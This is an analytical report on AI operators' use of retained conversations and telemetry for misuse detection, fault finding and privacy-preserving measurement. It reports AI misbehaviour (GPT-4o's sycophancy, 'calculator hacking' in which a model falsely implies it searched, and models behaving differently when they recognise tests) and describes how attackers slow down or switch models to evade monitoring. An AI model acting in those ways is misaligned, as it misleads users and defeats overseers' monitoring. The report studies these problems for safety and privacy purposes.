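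Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. That is reasonable, but monitoring traffic does not always require keeping the text. Suppose a bank sends 100,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500. The total rises by only 0.5%, which nobody would notice. Now suppose a classifier flags one in 1,000 of the bank's requests and one in 20 of the thief's. Daily flags rise from 100 to 125, and weekly flags rise from 700 to 875. Random variation would normally change the weekly total by only about 26 either way, so an operator that kept only daily counts could see that something had changed.

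The counts would not show whether the cause was a thief or a new team of security testers at the bank. Network addresses might help, unless the thief sent the requests through a server near the bank. A reviewer with access to the text could probably tell quickly, since a bank has little reason to look for weaknesses in a political party's website. The bank may be the best judge because it knows what its staff were doing, and it can also replace the key at once.

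### How much retained text adds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that hold the data. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as notable and novel, not typical. Outsiders learn almost nothing about the operations these companies missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the reports. The reports also contain judgements that outsiders cannot check. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer.

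The companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence, because publishing it could expose victims or help future attackers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to say that checking each request was enough, because it advertises zero retention to businesses. It conceded that this was not enough for some serious risks, but it did so while announcing a product it had designed to fill the gap.

A more specific objection is that Anthropic's reports are mostly evidence about other customers using weaker models. The retention rule affected only zero-retention customers, but most of the operations the company describes come from accounts whose text it could already read. Apart from one case of copying a model's capabilities, none involved the models covered by the rule. The stolen keys and the virus platform are more relevant, because they show how an attacker can reach a model through a trusted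 business. Anthropic can also reasonably argue that it should not wait for a disaster with a more capable model before monitoring it.

The choice of 30 days has even less support, as Anthropic's explanation of the rule includes no evidence for that period. The published cases include a ten-day investigation, three weeks of attacks on one stolen key and a campaign that lasted a month. They suggest that one day of stored text would be too little for some investigations, but they do not show that 30 days is much better than 14 or nearly as good as 90.

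Attackers can also stay below a time-based limit by working slowly. In the worked example, someone who sends two suspicious requests a day reaches 60 within the 30-day window, and the odds rise to 69 to 1. At one a day, the window never contains more than 30, and the odds stay at about 1 to 38. A running score can be kept after the text is deleted, so it could work better than stored conversations against a slow attacker. But the security tester's score would also keep rising for as long as she did her job. Slowing down does make AI less useful to attackers. The spies in the 2025 campaign relied on several operations per second, and at one request a day they would have lost most of the benefit of using AI.

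Other attackers will use a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. In Anthropic's cases, a developer of electronic-warfare software was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the virus platform's developers used a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse. Monitoring one service more closely will push some of this work onto models that nobody monitors.

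Driving a user to an alternative may still reduce the harm if the alternative is less capable. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used two older, weaker ones instead. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But the classifiers did not need a month of stored text to do this, and the benefit will shrink as downloadable models improve.

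Outside researchers could settle much of the dispute with a controlled test. An independent team would plant simulated attacks among ordinary traffic, including some spread over many accounts and some sent with a customer's stolen key. It would compare single-request checks, running scores, usage records and stored text kept for 7, 30 and 90 days, allowing each method the same number of false alarms. The team would need secure access to realistic traffic, which only the companies and their customers can provide. In the meantime, the companies could state in each threat report what first alerted them to the misuse and the age of the oldest conversation investigators needed. Neither detail would usually identify a victim, and the ages would provide the first real evidence for or against a 30-day retention period.

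## What is lost in finding faults and testing models

A model can do harm even when nobody is misusing it, for example by agreeing with a user's delusion or telling a patient the wrong dose. Operators test for such faults before release and use telemetry to find the ones the tests missed. An operator that collects no usage data depends much more on the tests, which are weakest at finding rare faults.

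### Why tests miss rare faults

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and a developer tests it on n conversations that are a random sample of real use. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do go well, the developer can't conclude that p is zero, but can rule out values so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

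p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of three in 10,000 conversations, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but the same service would produce it about ten times a day. The developer would need three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

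The formula is valid only if the test conversations resemble what people will actually ask. A large company can afford to run three million tests, but finding three million realistic conversations is much harder. Developers often choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail, which exposes known weaknesses quickly but shows little about how often the model will fail in ordinary use. The formula also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

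Live traffic contains the rare failures, but the operator still has to notice them. A classifier counts only the failures it was built to detect, so someone has to see or hear about an unfamiliar failure before a classifier can be built to count it.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

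From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unexpectedly sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the first. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

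The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A day after that bug appeared, Anthropic released new code for choosing each token. The code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips, and this fault sometimes made the model drop its most probable next token. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024 without realising that the workaround also hid this one. The fault was hard to investigate because the same prompt could succeed once and then fail, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic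 confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It also withdrew the code from Opus 3, after complaints that fitted the pattern, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the fault there.

Tests missed a bug that affected 0.8% of requests, and the rule of three can't explain why, because ten thousand tests sent through the same routing would have triggered it about 80 times. Anthropic's explanations include that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an affected answer could still pass, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a misrouted request was ten percentage points more likely to fail. The overall pass rate would drop by 0.08 points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% were. A test of 1,000 questions with a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so neither drop would stand out.

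Anthropic's privacy controls also made the investigation harder. They limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic did not estimate how much time this added to the investigation. It also admitted that it had failed to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change it had made that day. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, but did not propose loosening the controls.

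Reading conversations would have helped more with some of these bugs than with others. Anthropic could have detected the misrouting just by counting the short requests that reached the long-text servers. A program could check English answers for stray Thai characters and then delete the answers, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Stored examples would probably have helped most with the compiler fault, which engineers struggled to reproduce.

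In a similar case, users complained about Claude Code for two months before Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that three faults in the software around the model were responsible (Willison, 2026). One repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a user returned to an idle session, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic found that the faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, and that two unrelated experiments had made the problem harder for its staff to reproduce. Anthropic evidently did not find the cause quickly, even though Claude Code collects telemetry by default.

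### A flattering model at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release, most of which was favourable.

The model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, including most tests of behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

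The warning came from some of the experts who talk to each model before release, who thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI weighed the good figures against the experts' vague unease and released the update.

The telemetry misled OpenAI because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. A larger A/B test would only have measured that approval more precisely. Users' ratings may also have helped cause the fault. The update used them as an additional training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Someone reading the conversations behind the ratings might have spotted the problem, though probably only if they were looking for it.

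OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring early use, internal signals and feedback. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say whether usage data or complaints mattered more in those two days. Without telemetry it would still have received complaints, but it would have had more trouble telling whether they came from just a few vocal users.

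The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases for poor behaviour even when the figures look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

### How often users are in distress

OpenAI also admitted after the withdrawal that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun using ChatGPT for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or dependence. In the table, a poor answer is one that did not fully follow the company's guidelines, and the changes are from the August version of GPT-5 to a newer one.

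| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor answers in real use | Poor answers on difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | From 73% to 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (any sign of suicidal thoughts) | 65% | From 23% to 9% |
| Unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | From 50% to 3% |

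The first two columns describe users, so no test before release could have produced those figures. The other two show that tests can give a different impression of progress from real use. Poor answers about psychosis and mania fell by 89% on the tests but by 65% in real conversations. For suicide, the falls were similar, at 61% on the tests and 65% in real conversations. OpenAI chose these tests to be hard and warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

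Small classifier errors can distort the estimates of distress. If a classifier caught every message with signs of suicidal thoughts but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other messages, the measured rate would be 0.1% when the true rate was 0.05%. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change materially. Judging the answers is also difficult, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

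An operator can find a classifier's false alarms by reviewing the messages it flagged, but estimating how many it misses requires reading a sample of the messages it did not flag. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology, pointed out that outsiders do not know how often ChatGPT fails to alert parents of teenagers when it should. A parent who receives no alert has no reason to complain, so complaints will not show how often this happens.

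In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal plans or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people a week. The rate is older than the user count and may have changed. OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only across several messages. A count of individually worrying messages would miss some of those cases.

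More recent evidence suggests that the answers have improved. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, and its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers, including a team from the City University of New York and King's College London, also found improvements. Outsiders can test how a model responds to someone in danger, but they need the operator's data to learn how many users are in that situation.

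### What agents do in real use

Usage data has also shown how much freedom people give AI agents, which are models with tools for taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an automated system to analyse millions of interactions, so researchers did not have to read them.

In Claude Code, the median turn (the work between a user's instruction and the model's next stop) lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking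 every action and instead step in when something goes wrong.

A laboratory test of the model could not have predicted how its users would behave. But an operator can measure most of this behavior from timestamps and a record of approvals and interruptions, without storing conversations.

Anthropic did need content to judge what agents were doing for customers who build their own products on its API. It had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by the model to use a tool. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

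Even with this data, Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades were real or simulated, and it suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. It had no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. To protect customers' privacy, its system also excluded any group of actions that came from too few customers, so the study would have missed a dangerous use by one or two. The results are good evidence about common behaviour but poor evidence about rare behaviour. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in the same privacy-preserving way.

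### Tests built from past conversations

Old conversations can make tests of a new model more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a different model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. They used the share of bad answers to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release.

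The OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and Temporary Chats.

When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, got 7 of the same 13 right, about as many as guessing would.

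For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. They expected the forecasts to be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but overall they were not. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 where rates had really changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between their test system and the live one, which engineers may be able to remove.

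Real conversations are also useful because models find it hard to recognise them as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% of genuine ones that it mislabelled. It correctly identified 99 to 100% of the artificial tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. While the model was answering, its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test in only 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, but in up to 27% of the artificial tests of its alignment.

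Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A company that keeps no data from its customers could still collect test material like this from its staff.

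The method can find only failures that the sampled conversations provoke. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A new model may also attract uses that are missing from old conversations.

This is the clearest benefit of stored conversations in the evidence on testing, but it doesn't require an operator to store everyone's. The 1.3 million conversations, spread over several months, were a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic. An operator could keep a sample from people who agree and delete the rest, though volunteers may not be typical, as the Go team found. It would also have to keep refreshing the sample, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in service than from one model to the next. They suspect that recent conversations would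 give better forecasts.

### Substitutes for usage data

Operators that keep no conversations can look for faults in other ways, each with its own blind spots.

| Source | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users | Obvious ones, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Ones that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Paid or volunteer panels | Odd behaviour that ratings do not capture | Ones that affect only a few people |
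| Public chat collections | Common ones in ordinary conversation | Ones in agents and new kinds of use |
| Synthetic tests | Dangerous behaviour in situations that developers foresee | Ones in situations that nobody foresaw |
| Customers' own logs | Mistakes that take knowledge of the customer's business to recognise | Ones that are rare in any single customer's traffic |

User reports were essential in both of Anthropic's incidents, but they were slow. At first, the company could not tell the complaints of August 2025 from the usual grumbling. People also have to notice a fault to report it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to a person working with the model, but can go unnoticed for several tasks in an automated process.

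The people most at risk may be the least likely to complain. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reported that her therapist had not known she was suicidal, and that her parents learned of the conversations only months after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop. An operator that relied on user reports would have had no reason to examine how its model had answered her.

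Panels can provide much better information per conversation. Experts sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, while thousands of ratings could not have shown OpenAI what it was, and panel members can explain what bothered them. But a panel's size limits which faults it can find. Suppose 1,000 people each have 600 conversations with a model. If every conversation has the same small chance of failure, 600,000 clean conversations put the upper bound on that chance at one in 200,000. If the fault instead affects one person in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual language or medical condition, there is a 90% chance that nobody on the panel is affected, however many conversations they have. Panel members also know that someone will read their conversations, so they may avoid the subjects on which a bad answer would do most harm.

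With public collections of conversations, developers don't need to recruit a panel. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 of these chats to test recent OpenAI models. By the rule of three, a sample that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

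Forecasts from the old chats in WildChat were surprisingly accurate. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, they were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although it wasn't built to look for it. But for six types of misbehaviour associated with agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

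OpenAI could measure these errors only because it had private conversations to compare with WildChat. If every operator stopped keeping conversations, the public ones would still be usable, but no one could tell when the forecasts had gone out of date. The researchers want AI companies to keep checking newer public collections against their private data. That would let outsiders test models without seeing anyone's private chats, but some company would still have to keep a sample of those chats.

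Synthetic tests let developers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to arise. This makes them the best of these substitutes for finding a catastrophic failure that might happen once in ten million conversations. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates long artificial conversations designed to provoke behavior such as deception or resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll found that its ranking of 11 models put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order as a ranking based on ordinary WildChat prompts.

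The agreement may mean that everyday chats contain clues about behaviour in extreme situations, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. If the second is right, a good overall score is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour than it appears, and a developer would have to look at the results for each type of scenario.

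Business customers can keep their own logs even when the operator keeps none, and can judge some answers better than the operator could. An insurer, for example, knows whether a model quoted the right policy. It could also rerun old requests through a new model before switching to it, much as Williams and colleagues did, and send the operator only the failure rate. The insurer would have to be willing to do this work, and individual users usually couldn't do it.

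Customers also have trouble recognising a rare fault as part of a pattern. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, a company that sends 10,000 requests a day will see it about once every 100 days and probably dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such companies together would see it about ten times a day. They could discover the pattern only by reporting their cases to someone who compares them. Each report could contain just a description of the fault, the model's version and the time.

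## Measuring use without reading conversations

An operator needs only a total to learn how common a fault or a kind of misuse is, and it can estimate that total without receiving anyone's true answer. The estimate is less accurate than one based on true answers. The lost accuracy hardly matters if the question concerns a tenth of all users, but it can make a group of 50 users impossible to detect.

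### Randomised response

Survey researchers have used randomised response since the 1960s to ask about subjects people might lie about. Suppose software on each user's device can detect whether the user has asked a model for help breaking into other people's computers. When the operator asks, the device sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise, so nobody who sees a "yes" can be sure what that user did.

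The operator can still estimate the total. If k of n users have made such a request, the expected number of "yes" answers is

E(Y) = kp + (n − k)(1 − p)

Replacing E(Y) with Y, the number of "yes" answers that actually arrived, and solving for k gives the estimator:

k̂ = (Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The choice of p depends on how much privacy the operator wants to offer. Differential privacy expresses this as a parameter, ε, with a smaller ε meaning stronger privacy. One person's data can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise have been. This limit is a factor of 2.72 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5. When ε is 0, the results contain no information about anyone. In randomised response, a "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone who made the request as from someone who did not. Setting that ratio equal to e^ε, with ε = 1, gives p = 0.731, so about 27%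 of the answers are false.

Now suppose that the service has a million users and that 50 of them are abusive. False answers alone would produce about 268,941 "yes" answers, and the 50 abusive users would add only about 23 more. The number of "yes" answers also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(n × p(1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.197) ≈ 443

Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.462, gives a standard error of about 960 users for k̂. The operator could easily get an estimate of 900 abusive users or −800. A group would need roughly 1,900 members to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

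In return, each user gets strong protection. Someone who knew that 50 of the million users were abusive would put the chance that any given user is one of them at 1 in 20,000. A "yes" from that user's device would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 7,400.

The standard error of a count grows with the square root of the number of users, so estimates of a percentage become more accurate as a service grows. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning would mean 1,500 people on a service with a million users, too few to measure well. On a service with 900 million users, it would mean 1.35 million people, with a standard error of about 29,000, or 2%. At that size, mistakes by the classifier that detects those signs would matter much more than the noise.

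Randomised response is less suitable for measuring deliberate misuse, even on a very large service, because the answers come from the user's own device. An attacker who controls the device can make it send "no" every time.

### Adding noise to the total instead

If users trust someone to collect their true answers, that party can total the answers and add noise once, to the result. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of that size. The noise is usually a random number from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation √2/ε. For ε = 1, that is about 1.4 users, compared with 960 for randomised response.

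The operator might then see a count of 49 or 52 and know that a group of about 50 abusive accounts exists, but not which accounts are in it. The published number would have been almost as likely if any one of those accounts had not existed.

Publishing more counts weakens the guarantee because the parameters add up. If an operator published the count every day for 30 days with ε = 1 each time, the total parameter would be 30 for anyone who appeared in every count. The limit would be a factor of about ten trillion, which is no real protection. To keep the total at 1, the operator could use ε = 1/30 each day, but the noise would rise to about 42 users and nearly hide the group again. More careful accounting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

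The operator also has to decide whether to protect a whole person or a single conversation. Suppose it counts conversations, and one person may contribute up to 200 of them. Hiding all 200 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 283, which is 200 times as much as hiding one. But if the operator protects only single conversations, someone who discusses an illness in 50 of them is much less protected than someone who mentions it once.

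### Adding up answers that no server can read

The trusted party holds everyone's true answers, so a thief or a court could still get them. Secure aggregation avoids this by having each device split its answer into random numbers, called secret shares, and send each share to a different server. In the example below, the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,001 counts as 1.

| Device | True answer | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
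|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | 734 | 267 |
| Ben's | 0 | 418 | 582 |
| Chloe's | 1 | 95 | 906 |
| Total | 2 | 247 | 755 |

Each share looks like a random number to the server that receives it. The servers publish only their totals, which add up to 1,002, or 2 after wrapping around. Different organisations should run the servers, because the owners could work out every answer if they pooled the individual shares.

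An exact total can still reveal one person's answer. If the total covers Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana and Ben can pool their answers and subtract them to get Chloe's. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input privacy, which keeps the data hidden during the calculation, from output privacy, which stops people from inferring the data from the result. Secure aggregation provides only input privacy, so operators also add noise.

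Google has used secure aggregation for years, but its earlier versions required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer method that needs one message from each phone and adds up the data inside a trusted execution environment. The company wants to answer questions such as whether a translation model translates new slang poorly in one region, or whether people ignore suggested replies because they are socially awkward.

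Apple described its measurements for AI features in April 2025, including those for Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a user's description. Randomly chosen devices report whether a particular phrase has been used on them, and each device sometimes sends a random answer, as in randomised response. Apple sets the noise so that a phrase becomes visible only when hundreds of people have used it. For features that work on longer text, Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to devices. Each device compares these with a few of its user's recent emails and reports, with noise, which one is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are most realistic without receiving any real ones. Only people who have agreed to share analytics take part. The threshold of hundreds of users works for finding popular emoji, but it would also hide a group of 50 people doing something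 dangerous.

A phone can check for a phrase, but judging what a conversation is about takes a more capable model than most phones can run. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes how Google has a model label transcripts inside a trusted execution environment, which releases only anonymous totals. Google uses this method for Recorder, its transcription app. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* acknowledges that the privacy guarantee is subject to known weaknesses in the hardware. The method is also still limited in scale. According to slides from a 2026 conference held by USENIX, a computing association, Google was using a small, four-billion-parameter model on batches of up to about 100,000 inputs.

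### How Clio groups conversations

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to count. Anthropic built Clio to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
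2. A program converts these short answers into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
3. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the short answers in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
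6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which staff can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. They ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024 and found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of use. Smaller groups included people who wanted Claude to interpret their dreams or run a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

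Clio limits who reads conversations, but it does not reduce the number that Anthropic stores. It works on conversations Anthropic has already stored, and the researchers excluded customers with zero retention. A court order or a break-in could therefore expose the same text as it could without Clio.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 categories. On a separate set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right, which is the more relevant figure for safety work. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

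They also used 5,000 real conversations to test how much private information remained at each stage. An automated check found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the final descriptions. In a separate test, the check judged 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. These are good results for accidental leaks, but the researchers did not test whether someone could cause a leak on purpose.

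### Clio in safety investigations

Clio helped Anthropic find coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but investigators concluded that someone was running the accounts together to produce spam, and Anthropic closed the accounts. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to several accounts being used to resell access to Claude.

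However, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. This version skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations before deciding whether to act. The spam network is good evidence that grouping conversations can reveal coordinated misuse, but it doesn't show that an operator could have stopped the spammers with only anonymous totals.

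Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes by its safety classifiers, and this needs much less information about individuals. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 500,000 conversations for signs of harm, then compared its average rating for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the groups where they differed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

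An engineer doesn't need to know whose CVs a classifier flagged to correct it. But the comparison can miss harmful requests because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct. If the model and the classifiers both rate a harmful kind of request as harmless, the comparison will show no disagreement, and nobody will have a reason to look at those requests.

Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections, when it thought unforeseen problems might arise. The researchers caution that Clio cannot prove a kind of misuse is absent. It is also not useful for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

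### When nobody can check the summaries

In 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups use it for their own studies. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. According to Anthropic, the Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people were delegating tasks that affected others or were hard to undo.

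The pilot's results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where nobody could read the conversations to find the mistakes. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

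Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains why such errors tend to exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation and don't offer "nothing" as an answer, it will find something. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with a fixed set of categories, not with the groups, and to use the groups to understand what each category contains.

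The published accuracy figures cover only questions about a conversation's topic. The researchers had not tested questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, so an operator would still need someone to read a sample of conversations to measure how often its model flatters people.

### An audit and an attack

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

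Minimum sizes can also fail because readers can work out a withheld figure by subtraction. If a table covers 100 conversations and reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy violation only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a more determined attacker, who can add conversations to the data and already knows a few facts about the target. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with artificial medical ones, and tried to discover each artificial patient's illness. With 1,000 public chats and Claude models, they succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% when guessing from the facts they already knew. With 100,000 chats and more known about each patient, a cautious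 version of the attack worked on only about 2%, but every illness it named was correct. The researchers also found that automated privacy checks failed to detect major leaks.

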